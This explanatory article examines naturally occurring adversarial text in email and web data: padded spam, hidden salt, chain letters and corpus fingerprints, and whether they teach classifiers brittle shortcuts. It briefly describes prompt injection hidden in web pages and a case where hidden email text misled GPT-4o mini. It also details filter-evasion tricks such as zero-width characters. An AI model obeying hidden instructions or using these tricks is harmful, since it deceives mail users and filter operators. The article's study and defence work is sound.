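# Naturally occurring adversarial text in real datasets, and whether it teaches models brittle shortcuts

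## What naturally occurring adversarial text is

Naturally occurring adversarial text is text in real emails or web pages that can mislead a machine-learning model trained or run on them. People wrote it for their own reasons, not as a test for a model. It matters most for classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as spam and legitimate mail, because engineers train them on collections of these emails and pages. Bobe, Vetaw and colleagues proposed in *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) that such text in standard email datasets teaches phishing detectors rules that fail on new mail.

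Two emails show the range. One is a spam message reproduced in *A Suffix Tree Approach To Email Filtering* (Pampapathi, Mirkin and Levene, 2005). It offers "meds online", gives a link, and then adds forty words of text like "known are can Commons the be definition. Commons UK great public principal work". The words look as if they were picked at random from a government budget report, and the spammer added them to get past a filter. The other email is a chain letter, perhaps a joke, that ends by telling the reader to "forward this to 10 friends". Its writer had no filter in mind, and it causes trouble only because an instruction to pass something on looks a bit like the instructions scammers give.

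### How a classifier learns

An engineer who wants a spam filter starts with a pile of emails and a label for each one: spam for unsolicited mail, ham for the mail that people want. A training program then works out which features of the text go along with which label. Naive Bayes, the method behind many early filters, does this by counting words. For each label it estimates the probability of a word as

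P(word | label) = (1 + occurrences of the word under that label) / (M + occurrences of all words under that label)

where M is the number of different words the filter keeps track of. When a new email comes in, the filter multiplies these probabilities together for every word in the message, once for ham and once for spam, weights each product by how common that label was in training, and compares the two.

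Padding lets a spammer exploit that multiplication. Suppose "meds" turns up forty times as often in spam as in ham, while each of the forty padding words turns up a tenth more often in ham than in spam. Other things being equal, the padding multiplies the odds of ham by 1.1 to the fortieth power, or about 45, which outweighs "meds", and the filter lets the message through. These numbers are invented, and Pampapathi and colleagues point out that most filters of this type throw out very common words such as "an" and "can".

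Newer classifiers, including language models fine-tuned (trained further) on labelled email, pick up much richer features than single words. But they still learn only from texts and labels, which don't specify what makes an email spam. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, explains that a model trained on such a loosely defined task can use whatever happens to predict the label.

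To check the result, the engineer normally sets aside a random part of the labelled emails before training, called the held-out test set. The model doesn't see these emails during training, so a good score on them rules out plain memorising. It rules out little else, because a random split almost guarantees that the test emails come from the same mailboxes, years and senders as the training emails.

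### Hand-crafted examples and natural text

Most research on misleading inputs instead uses hand-crafted adversarial examples, which are inputs that a researcher or an algorithm deliberately altered so that a particular model gets them wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces early demonstrations to 2004, when researchers showed that such examples exist for the simple linear classifiers used in spam filters. About a decade later, other researchers found an efficient way to make them. An algorithm calculates which small change to the input would most worsen the model's answer, makes that change, and repeats the process if necessary. An attacker who can't see inside the model can still send it inputs and observe its outputs, and recent methods often succeed with fewer than 1,000 such queries.

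People write naturally occurring adversarial text, and their misspellings often differ from those that attack programs generate. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested how well three published programs imitate people who disguise offensive words, by generating every disguised spelling the programs could produce and searching for those spellings in real comments. TextBugger, which imitates typing errors, came closest. For five common swear words, at least 50 different Reddit commenters had used 51.6% of its spellings. For a list of some 3,000 offensive words, only 7.1% of its spellings appeared anywhere in 34 million comments on news sites. The figure for the other two programs was at most 3.2%. Tests with machine-made misspellings therefore rely largely on spellings that hardly anyone uses. They also miss disguises that the programs' rules don't cover, such as writing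 "democRATs", hyphenating "de-pres-sion" or stretching a word out with extra letters.

An algorithm builds a crafted adversarial example to fool one model, or a stand-in for it. A spammer usually can't see the recipient's filter, so they pad the message in the hope of passing whatever filter is there. Someone writing a chain letter isn't targeting any model. Even determined attackers seem to use crude methods. NIST describes a study that identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none had used optimisation.

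The two kinds of material can be hard to tell apart. Le and colleagues also built an attack program that collects disguised spellings from real posts and tries them on a chosen model, word by word, until the model's answer changes. People wrote every piece of the resulting text, but it still counts as hand-crafted because the program picked and arranged the pieces to beat that model.

Labels can be unreliable for both altered and natural text, but for different reasons. Someone who alters a text by hand or by algorithm usually assumes that the old label still fits. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, a survey of work on language models, cite a study in which, for a significant portion of altered texts, the old label no longer held or human raters disagreed about the new one. Natural text has no earlier version to inherit a label from, so its label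 comes from whoever sorted the collection. Padded spam is easy to label because it is still spam, but the chain letter is harder. The description of UCI's *Spambase*, a much-used dataset from 1999, counts chain letters as spam. Someone sorting a collection of office mail could just as reasonably label the same letter ham, since a colleague sent it and nobody was selling anything. Neither label would be an error, exactly, but the two collections would use different definitions of "spam", and a model trained on one would appear to make mistakes on the other.

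The last difference is the stage at which the text reaches the model, which security researchers also use to classify attacks. In an evasion attack, someone alters the input to a model already in use. In a poisoning attack, someone who controls part of the training data inserts or changes examples. Hand-crafted adversarial examples are normally used for evasion. Natural text can appear at both stages, since a padded spam message that gets past a filter today may end up in training data next year. That isn't poisoning in NIST's sense, because no adversary set out to corrupt the dataset, and the people who assembled it collected the spam along with everything else.

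The long record of experiments with hand-crafted text is therefore weak evidence about naturally occurring text such as chain letters. Wang and colleagues cite work on image classifiers in which robustness to artificial changes gave little or no robustness to natural ones, and they describe the connection between the two as underexplored.

### Evasive text, lookalike text and corpus fingerprints

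Researchers have used the name "natural adversarial" for at least three different kinds of material, which have less in common than the shared name suggests.

Evasive text is what people write to get past a filter or steer an automated reader. The forty words of official prose are an example of salting, which means adding irrelevant text to a message, often where the human reader can't see it. Hidden content is far more common in spam than in legitimate email, according to *Too salty to handle*, a report from the security research group Cisco Talos. Other evasive text breaks up the words a filter looks for. Pampapathi and colleagues reprint one message that sells "Vi.agr.a", and another that buries its product names in random capital letters, between long runs of dictionary words beginning with z. They also observe that as filters adapt, old tricks fade and new ones spread. A dataset therefore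 contains the tricks of its own period, which may be of little use for recognising later ones. A more recent form of evasive text is prompt injection, which is text worded as an instruction and placed in material that a language model reads. A web page might include such an instruction in white letters on a white background.

Lookalike text is harmless text, written without intent to deceive, that resembles an attack on the surface. The standard example is a chain letter, and another is an ordinary work email that tells a colleague to "see the attachment." Any adversarial quality comes from the resemblance, so what counts as lookalike text depends on which attacks the person classifying it has in mind.

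A corpus fingerprint is a word or format that reveals which collection a text came from, and so predicts its label only inside that dataset. *Spambase* has a famous one. Its legitimate mail came from filed work and personal messages, while its spam came from a postmaster and individuals who had reported it. As a result, the word "george" and the telephone area code 650 both indicate legitimate mail. On average, "george" makes up 1.27% of the words in a legitimate message and 0.00%, to two decimal places, in a spam message. A classifier could do quite well on this dataset by relying on the absence of "george" to identify spam, but that rule would be useless for anyone whose friends and colleagues have other names.

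The rule would be excellent for George, however. UCI, the university archive that hosts the dataset, explains on its description page that such words are useful for a personal spam filter, but that anyone who wants a general one must either mask them or gather a very wide range of legitimate mail. The text itself is fine, and the problem arises when someone uses the filter for a purpose that the collection doesn't fit.

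"George" is adversarial only in a very loose sense. Fingerprints still belong in the discussion because they are another possible explanation when a detector trained on an old email collection does badly on new mail. The cause might be the chain letters in the collection, the padded spam, or the fact that all the ham came from one company. These causes need different remedies, since deleting every chain letter from *Spambase* would leave "george" in place.

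### Selection by failure

An older use of "natural" in this field comes from work on images. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) looked for unaltered photographs that classifiers got wrong. They downloaded pictures for 200 object categories from sites such as Flickr and iNaturalist, and ran them through two classifiers built on ResNet-50, a widely used image model. They discarded every picture that the classifiers got right, along with any for which either classifier gave the correct answer more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear, and picked clear images by eye. For dragonflies, the classifiers' filtering cut 81,413 pictures to 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions cut those to 1,452, and 80 were finally kept. The full set, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images. DenseNet-121, which played no part in the selection,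 scored about 2% on it, while ordinary classifiers score 90% or more on the usual images of the same categories. The researchers estimated human accuracy at roughly 90%.

*Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024) writes this sense of the term as a formula:

A = {x ∈ S | O(x) ≠ F(x)}

Here S is the set of all realistic, naturally occurring inputs, O(x) is the true label of an input x, and F(x) is the label that the classifier F gives it. Which inputs count as adversarial depends on F, although the DenseNet result shows that different models can share many of their mistakes.

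Evasive text, lookalike text and corpus fingerprints are defined differently, by who wrote a text, what it resembles or where it came from. Padded spam is evasive text even if every filter catches it, and then it isn't in A. Selecting examples by failure also doesn't identify why the model failed. A photograph can get into ImageNet-A because of an odd background, a strange angle or a resemblance nobody has noticed. ImageNet-A is also meant only for testing, as *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) notes, which makes it a poor guide to what a training set teaches. A text that teaches a bad rule will often be one that the trained model classifies correctly, since the rule fits it, so a search for the model's failures would miss it.

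### Shortcuts, and two kinds of harm

A bad rule of this type is usually called a shortcut. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions, such as real use. In their simplest demonstration, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on held-out pictures with the same arrangement, but it fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned position rather than shape. The held-out test could not have revealed this, because classifying by position and classifying by shape both give the right answer on pictures from the same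 source. Telling the two rules apart requires pictures from a systematically different source.

Language models do similar things. *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* (Du, He and colleagues, 2022) describes models that had to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and tended to answer yes whenever the text contained a word like "never" or "no". The paper lists writing style as another cue (any feature of a text that a model could use to predict the label). Style is more worrying than single words for email, because a collection of office mail and a collection of scams differ in tone throughout.

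*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls a correlation spurious when it links the label to a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task, and uses the term "shortcut" only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those created by how the data was collected. Email has both kinds: spammers hide text more often than other people, so that link will hold in the next collection too, at least until their habits change, while the link between "george" and ham arose because the data came from a few people who donated their mail.

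Discussions of adversarial text often run together two different harms. The first is that a text can fool a finished model. Spam padded with official words may get through a filter, for example, but the filter's rules don't change. The second is that a text can teach a model a bad rule during training. Suppose a training set contains a few hundred chain letters labeled ham, and the model learns to treat "forward this" as a sign of legitimate mail. It will classify the chain letters correctly, but it may later let through a phishing email that asks an employee to forward an invoice. Someone looking at that email would be unlikely to trace the error to a twenty-year-old chain letter.

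Padded spam fools a filter that has never seen padding, but training the filter on that spam with the correct label may help it resist the trick. NIST counts adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data, among the most promising defences against evasion. Training on padded spam may also teach the filter to treat words from the padding, such as "Commons" and "Committee", as signs of spam, and it could then block legitimate newsletters from Parliament. Reasoning alone can't settle which effect is larger.

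The two harms also call for different evidence. Running trained models on the text and counting their mistakes can show that it fools them. Showing that models learn bad rules from it requires training a model with the text and again without it, then comparing the two on mail from another source. Finding the text in a dataset, in any quantity, shows only that a model could have learned from it. The claim about brittle shortcuts is about what models learn, so it needs evidence from models trained on real collections, with the text in its actual quantity and with its actual labels. The evidence has to show whether those models learn rules that fail on other mail, and whether they would learn better ones if the text were removed.

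## Theory: how a phrase in the training data becomes a classifier's rule

A classifier can learn a rule from a phrase only if the phrase goes along with a label in the training data. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, define a data artifact as a cue A and a label Y for which

P(Y = y | A = a) ≠ P(Y = y)

This means that knowing a text contains the cue changes the probability of the label. The definition is very broad, covering both "George" in *Spambase* and "meds" in almost any collection of spam.

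The definition also covers only the data, and a model may use only some of the artifacts in it. In a standard dataset of sentence pairs, the odds that two sentences contradict each other are 2.86 times higher when "never" appears, but a model trained on those pairs may not rely on "never". Ravuru and Srivastava tested for such reliance by editing ten cues out of the sentences and checking whether the predictions changed. The language model BERT depended on nine of the cues, and RoBERTa, a similar model, depended on six. For models that judge the sentiment of reviews, the same procedure found artifacts in the data but none that the models used.

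### Why training rewards any cue that predicts

Training usually means choosing the model's parameters to make the average error on the training examples as small as possible:

(1/N) × Σ loss(prediction for text i, label of text i)

A cue affects this sum only by moving predictions closer to the labels or further from them, whether or not the cue is relevant to the task.

Suppose a simple filter gives each message a probability of being ham, and its weight for the phrase "forward this" starts at zero. With the usual loss function, training raises the weight if more of the messages containing the phrase are ham than the filter predicts from their other words, and lowers it if fewer are. If 40 are ham and the filter predicts 35, the weight rises until the prediction reaches 40. So training gives the phrase a nonzero weight unless the other words already account for the labels.

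*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* gives several reasons why a model would prefer a bad cue even when better evidence is available. Training tends to find whichever rule is easier to learn, and the bad cue may also be less noisy than the relevant one. Very large models can then memorise the few training examples that the bad rule gets wrong, so they fit the data without learning a better rule. In phishing, the relevant fact is often that the sender is lying about who they are, which is hard to tell from the text, whereas a phrase like "forward this" is easy to spot.

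### One phrase in a spam filter

Suppose a training set has 10,000 ham messages and 10,000 spam messages, and "forward this" occurs in 40 of the ham and 4 of the spam. (The numbers are invented.) The filter is a naive Bayes model like the one that Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, tested on real mail, which considers only whether a word is present in a message. The filter compares the two rates:

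P(phrase | ham) / P(phrase | spam) = (40/10,000) / (4/10,000) = 10

The next steps are easier to follow in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of ham divided by the probability of spam, because multiplying ratios becomes adding their logarithms. The logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the phrase adds about 2.3 to the log-odds of ham. (Adding 1 to each count, as in the earlier formula, would reduce the ratio from 10 to about 8.) The phrase's absence lowers the log-odds by only 0.004.

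Now take a spam message whose other words give log-odds of 4 in favour of spam, and add phrases of this strength.

| Phrases in the message | Log-odds of spam | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 98% |
| One | 1.7 | 85% |
| Two | −0.6 | 35% |

If the message contains two such phrases, a filter that picks the more probable label delivers it. Real filters often require more certainty before blocking a message, because losing a legitimate message is worse than seeing a spam one. Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe a filter that blocks a message only if the probability of spam exceeds 99.9%, or log-odds of about 6.9. At that threshold, a single phrase would get a spam message with log-odds of 8 through the filter.

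The table assumes that the two phrases are independent within each label, so the presence of one doesn't make the other more likely. Naive Bayes makes this assumption about all features, and real text often violates it. If all 40 ham occurrences come from copies of one chain letter, "forward this" and "10 friends" will always appear together. Seeing both is then no more informative than seeing one, but the filter still adds 2.3 twice. A widely copied letter can therefore teach the filter a whole set of phrases, each with its full weight.

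Overall test accuracy barely reflects any of this. A random test set of 2,000 messages from the same collection would contain the phrase four or five times, nearly always in ham, where the rule helps. Even if the filter let through every spam message containing the phrase, its accuracy on the whole collection would fall by only 4 in 20,000, or 0.02 percentage points. If the two phrases occur independently, about one spam message in six million would contain both. But a scammer who happened to use both in a template would benefit with every message sent from it.

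In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) suggest separately scoring a classifier on texts where a cue points to the wrong label. Their example is the name Spielberg, which predicts good film reviews because many of his films got them. The texts to check are therefore bad reviews that mention him. In the email example, they are spam messages containing "forward this". The whole collection has four of these, and a test set of 2,000 would probably have none, so someone would have to find more.

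A phrase that is equally common in both labels does no such harm. With 40 occurrences in ham and 40 in spam, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the spam message's score stays at 4 however many such phrases it contains. If the labels differ in size, the rates must be equal rather than the counts, so 40 in 10,000 ham messages and 10 in 2,500 spam messages would have the same effect. This holds however much the phrase resembles an attack, so a thousand chain letters spread evenly over the two labels would not teach this filter to associate forwarding with either one.

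A model that reads combinations of words could still learn a bad rule from a dataset in which no single word predicts the label. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) gives a tiny training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word occurs equally often under both labels, but a model could memorise the pairs, conclude that "very good" is always positive, and get "not very good" wrong.

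### The competency assumption and its test

In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues turned the idea of equal frequency into a standard for datasets. They assume that in any task that requires understanding language, no single word should predict the label by itself. "Amazing" is common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows it can also appear in a sarcastic or negated sentence. With two equally common labels, the assumption requires P(label | word) = 0.5 for every word. They call tasks that meet this assumption competency problems and count any departure from it as spurious.

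To explain how departures arise, they imagine someone collecting examples from a perfectly balanced source. Whenever a certain word appears with the "wrong" label, the collector throws the example away with probability r and draws another. Among the examples containing the word, the share with the favoured label then becomes

1 / (2 − r)

In the spam example, 40 of the 44 messages with the phrase (91%) are ham. This corresponds to r = 0.9, as if the collection had lost nine in ten of the spam messages that contained the phrase. Taking ham from an office where chain letters circulate, and spam from somewhere else, could have the same result without anyone deleting messages. Collecting more mail in the same way doesn't help, because the share stays at 91% and only becomes more certain.

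Gardner and colleagues then test whether a word's share could have arisen by chance:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here p̂ is the observed share of the label among the word's occurrences, p₀ is the share expected if the word were uninformative, and n is the number of occurrences. For "forward this", p̂ is 40/44, p₀ is 0.5 and n is 44, so z is about 5.4. The formula is an approximation that works best for large n, but an exact calculation leads to the same conclusion. If each of the 44 messages were equally likely to be ham or spam, 40 or more would be ham about nine times in a billion.

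A dataset contains thousands of words, however, and some will look unbalanced by chance. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 words in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. At a significance level of 1%, about 280 words would appear significant by chance even if none were informative. They used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of tests. This raises the required z from about 2.3 to 5.0, which "forward this" still exceeds. Ravuru and Srivastava use a less strict correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the cues it flags, and then retest those cues on a separate part of the data.

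A phrase can influence a filter without passing the test. When ham and spam are equally common, z can't exceed the square root of n, so under the Bonferroni correction a phrase with fewer than 25 occurrences can't pass even if all of them are in ham. Naive Bayes has no such minimum. Ten occurrences in ham and none in spam would give a ratio of about 11 after adding 1 to each count, slightly more than "forward this" gets. Conversely, a word with 52% of its occurrences in ham would pass after about 15,400 occurrences but add only 0.08 to the log-odds. The test also treats occurrences as independent, but 40 copies of one letter are closer to a single observation.

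Still, frequent words with slight imbalances do seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave one-word inputs to a language model trained on SNLI and compared words with high and low z for each label. The model gave the associated label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the high-z words. For another model, trained on about a hundredth as much data, the difference was 2 points. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, and a model may treat the same words differently in a full sentence.

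### When a single word is good evidence

One objection is that some single words are legitimate evidence. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, compares "pizza" and "amazing" in a restaurant review that praises the pizza. Both words might predict a good review, but a customer could easily dislike pizza, while few would use "amazing" as an insult. Changing "pizza" to "movie" usually doesn't change the sentiment, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it. For no word to be informative, people would have to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". Almost no real dataset would meet that standard, so Eisenstein concludes that someone who knows the subject has to decide which correlations are a threat.

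*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) makes a similar distinction using two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that a text's label would change if another suitable word replaced the one being tested. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the word to a text with a different label would change that label to the first text's. "Titanic" scores low on both in a film review, so a model should ignore it. "Not" scores high on necessity but low on sufficiency, so a model has to use it and goes wrong only if it ignores the surrounding words.

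Spam doesn't fit this scheme very well. An unsolicited advertisement is still spam if "meds" is changed to "books". Androutsopoulos and colleagues point out that a message is spam because it is mass-mailed, not because of its content. By the necessity test, almost every word in a spam message is therefore irrelevant, but filters that count words still work well because spammers write in a recognisable style about a narrow range of subjects. Phishing fits better, since a request for a password is part of what makes a message phishing. The words "forward this" don't make a message either ham or phishing, so they are a plausible example of a bad cue.

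Gardner and colleagues agree that relying on "amazing" is useful for classifying film reviews accurately. They object to it only when the goal is to build or test a machine that understands language. A spam filter's goal is clearly accurate classification. Schwartz and Stanovsky add that removing every correlation, including those between combinations of words, would leave a model nothing to learn from. The z-test is useful for finding phrases to examine, but a high score isn't evidence that a phrase should be removed.

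### Cues that are real but that people don't notice

So far, the bad cues have been ones that a person could recognise as irrelevant. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that image classifiers also rely on cues that truly predict the label but that people don't notice. They write a label as y = +1 or −1 and a feature as a function f that turns an input x into a number. A feature is useful if it goes along with the label on average:

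E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robust if it stays useful after an adversary makes the worst permitted change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful feature that fails the robustness condition is non-robust. Ordinary training does not penalize a model for relying on it, because only usefulness affects the average error.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues took small photographs in ten categories and picked a category at random for each one. They changed the pixels very slightly until a standard classifier put the photograph in that category, then relabelled it to match. To a person, these looked like ordinary photographs with mostly wrong labels. They trained a new classifier on these photographs alone and tested it on normal ones with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing. In a harder version,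 they gave all the photographs from the same original category the same wrong label, so a classifier that relied on visible shapes would learn the wrong answers. The new classifier still got 43.7% right. It must have learned from the tiny changes, so those changes contained patterns that also predict the labels of normal photographs.

Later work has narrowed the claim. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, attributed at least 23.5 points of one version's 88% accuracy to faint traces of robust features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that exploit quirks of one classifier and no real pattern in the data. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the original result but found that some adversarial examples exploit real patterns and others exploit quirks, with quirks accounting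 for many of the successes when the changes were very small. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to interference inside networks that represent more features than they have neurons, and see no consensus on the mechanism. These disputes concern why tiny changes fool image classifiers, and none undermines the more modest point that training picks up predictive patterns whether or not people notice them. That point probably holds for text too, although words can't change by invisible amounts as pixels can.

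This makes the word "spurious" ambiguous. In statistics, it normally describes a correlation that comes from coincidence or a hidden common cause. The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found predict the labels of photographs the classifier has never seen, and they are not accidents of the sample or labeling errors. People object to them because they wanted the classifier to use something else. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, find that researchers often call a correlation spurious because of what it does to a model's performance or fairness, rather than because it meets a formal definition. For a phishing detector, it is more useful to ask whether a cue will keep working, and against whom, than whether it is spurious.

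### False cues and cues an adversary can change

Some cues, like "george", predict the label only in the collection they came from. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) traces spurious correlations to a factor that is informative about both the text and the label in the training data. In email collections, that factor is often where the messages came from. Androutsopoulos and colleagues built their dataset from 2,412 messages sent to a moderated mailing list for linguists and 481 spam messages that one of them had received. Talk of syntax would predict ham in that dataset because the ham came from the linguists' list.

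Other cues hold everywhere, but an adversary can easily change them. For example, Cisco Talos reported that hidden text is far more common in spam than in legitimate mail, so treating it as a sign of spam is a sound inference. Spammers can respond by leaving it out, losing only whatever benefit it gave them.

Phrases that indicate legitimate mail are even easier to exploit. Suppose "see you at lunch" is ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam, in every office in the world. It would get the same 2.3 as "forward this", and a spammer could paste it into a message without giving anything up. Removing the signs of spam can be harder, because the spammer needs the link and the offer to make money.

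Testing on mail from another company should immediately reveal a classifier's reliance on the linguists' vocabulary. It wouldn't reveal the weakness of relying on hidden text or "see you at lunch", because those cues would keep working until spammers reacted. Removing the linguists' words from the training data eliminates a false rule, but doing the same with hidden text discards good evidence.

### The conditions for a shortcut

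Natural text has to meet three conditions to teach a model a shortcut.

The cue must appear in a larger share of one label's examples than of the other's. For models that weigh words jointly, it must also help predict the label beyond what the other words already do.

The cue must also occur often enough for the model to learn it, and how often depends on the model. One occurrence is enough for naive Bayes, since a phrase seen once in ham and never in spam gets a ratio of 2 after adding 1 to each count. But the filters that Androutsopoulos and colleagues built used at most 700 words, chosen for how much information they gave about the label across all messages, so a phrase found in 0.2% of messages might well have been excluded. For language models, researchers have measured the threshold by planting cues in training data.

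Finally, the correlation must break in later use. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) defines an artifact as a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but not in the task people want the model to do. In the spam example, suppose the phrase stays in 0.4% of ham while its rate in spam rises from 0.04%. Once that rate reaches 0.4%, the phrase is no longer evidence for either label. Above 0.4%, it is evidence of spam, but the filter still adds 2.3 in favour of ham. Counting phrases in the training set can't reveal whether this will happen. If people stop sending that kind of chain letter and scammers never adopt its wording, the filter can keep its bad rule about "forward this" for years without making any extra mistakes.

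## Counts of evasive text in email and on web pages

Evasive text can teach a model a shortcut only if the training data contains enough of it. Such text is common in email. About a quarter of the messages in one hand-checked sample of phishing emails from 2024 contained hidden filler. It seems to be rare on the web, where the largest published search found instructions aimed at AI systems on about 8 pages per million. Both figures depend heavily on where the researchers got their material and what they looked for.

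### Forms of salting

Cisco Talos monitored hidden salt in email from March 2024 to July 2025 and found it most often in the body of the message. Spammers also salted attachments and, less often, the message header and the preheader, which is the short preview that an inbox shows after the subject line. One phishing email that impersonated the insurer Blue Cross Blue Shield had a hidden preheader reading "FOUR yummy soup recipes just for you!"

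The salt usually consists of characters, paragraphs or comments. Spammers insert characters into words that a filter might look for. Some use random letters and hide them from the reader. Others use zero-width characters, as in a phishing email that put them between the letters of "Norton LifeLock". The reader sees the normal brand name, but a program searching for the exact name may not find it.

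Salted paragraphs have nothing to do with the visible message. One attachment displayed a Microsoft SharePoint logo and a button, but also contained hidden German phrases that didn't form coherent sentences. Spammers also scatter irrelevant comments, which are notes in a page's code that browsers don't display, through HTML attachments (attached web pages). For example, they put comments between the pieces of an encoded link so that a security program has trouble reassembling it.

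These forms would affect a classifier's training differently. Inserted characters split "Norton" into fragments that rarely occur in legitimate mail, and a model could learn these as signs of spam. A hidden paragraph adds ordinary words, like the official prose that spammers used as padding twenty years ago. Comments don't affect a classifier that reads only the displayed text.

Senders use some salt to confuse a different part of the filter. An English phishing email impersonating the retailer Harbor Freight contained hidden French words, which confused the program Microsoft uses to identify a message's language. Cisco Talos also showed that hidden text can mislead a language model. Given the code of a phishing email, GPT-4o mini, a small model, correctly labeled the sender's intent as requesting an action. When the email contained some extra hidden text, the model labeled the intent as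 scheduling a meeting.

### Hidden text in spam and legitimate mail

Cisco Talos reported a higher rate of hidden content in spam after searching email from 30 July to 1 September 2025 for nine styling instructions that can hide text, such as a font size of zero.

However, legitimate senders use the same instructions for other purposes. A newsletter may contain one layout for phones and another for computers, and hide whichever the reader doesn't need. Marketing emails often hide a tracking pixel, a tiny image that lets the sender know when someone has opened the message. The search counted all of these as hidden content, so it overstates how much ham contains the kind of hidden text spammers use.

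The choice of emails is a bigger problem. Customers had reclassified these emails, which normally means that they disagreed with the filter. Much of the spam had therefore probably got past the filter, and if salting works, such spam will contain more salt than usual. Similarly, if the filter treats hidden text as suspicious, the ham it wrongly blocked will contain more hidden text than ordinary ham. The comparison is decent evidence that hidden content is more common in spam, but it doesn't show how much hidden content a typical mailbox contains.

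Dalmiere, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics*, counted by hand instead. They compared the code of 386 phishing emails, which people had reported to the French organisation Signal Spam during 2024, with what the recipients would see. They found that 59 emails (15.3%) hid meaningful text, including news articles, Wikipedia passages and routine messages from businesses, and 58 (15.1%) hid long strings of random characters. Nearly a third of the emails with random strings also hid meaningful text, so about a quarter of the sample had at least one of the two.

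Other emails disguised their content without hiding text on the page. An email can contain both a formatted and a plain-text version, and some programs read only the plain text. In 81 emails (21.0%), the sender put different, often harmless text in the plain-text version. The most common trick, found in 181 emails (47.0%), was to put the message in an image. A classifier that reads only text would learn very little about phishing from these emails.

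The sample was large enough to keep the margin of error within five percentage points, but that calculation assumes a random sample of phishing emails. People report only the emails that reach them and that they recognise as phishing, so the sample may contain more successful evasion and fewer of the most convincing messages than phishing in general.

It's also unclear how well hiding text works. Dalmiere and colleagues ran the emails through SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter, and compared the scores. Putting the message in an image was associated with a slightly lower spam score, and so was encoding the text in a format that a program has to decode before reading. Neither kind of hidden text had a statistically significant association with the score. The estimates for hidden text pointed towards higher scores but were very imprecise. Other filters may respond differently.

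Standard research datasets may contain less evasive text than real mail does. According to Dalmiere and colleagues, people who assemble or use collections such as Enron and SpamAssassin often exclude messages that look corrupted or anomalous, which tends to remove heavily disguised ones. A model trained on the cleaned data has fewer chances to learn a bad rule from salt but is also less prepared for salted mail.

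### Older spam and a recent campaign

Betts, Biddle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Content Concealment in Email*, studied an archive of 8.3 million spam messages that decoy addresses received between 2003 and 2018. To find hidden text, they made two lists of words for each email. One list (A) came from the email's code, and the other (B) came from a program that reads text in pictures, which they ran on an image of the displayed email. They measured the difference between the lists as

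1 − (number of words in both A and B) / (number of words in either)

This measure is 0 if the lists contain the same words and 1 if they have none in common. A high value doesn't prove that text was hidden, because the program sometimes misreads the picture, so they also checked 984 emails by hand. They found hidden content in 370 of them. Spammers had hidden whole blocks of text in 214 emails, used hidden characters to break up suspicious words in 186, and inserted hidden words into sentences in 23. Some emails used more than one method. None of the emails from after 2011 had hidden words inserted into sentences.

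In one of the emails, from July 2007, the visible message is fourteen words long, offering to solve the customer's problems and asking them to click a link. Below it are more than a hundred words of fragments about Java and software design patterns, in white letters on a white background. A classifier that takes the email's code as input would therefore process text that is mostly about programming.

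Of the 984 spam emails sampled, 370 (37.6%) hid text, but the sample wasn't designed to measure the share of all spam that does. Betts and colleagues tried to cover every year, a range of email lengths and a range of differences between the two lists, so unusual emails are overrepresented. They had also excluded emails in other languages and emails that load images from elsewhere. Of the archive's messages, 60% had no HTML to display, so they couldn't use styling to hide text. Those messages could still contain visible padding, which a search for hidden text doesn't count.

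Their results also suggest that a search like the one by Cisco Talos misses many cases. In 264 of the 370 emails, the spammer had given the text a colour close to its background, and in 90 of them this was the only trick. A search for the nine styling instructions would not find white text on a white background.

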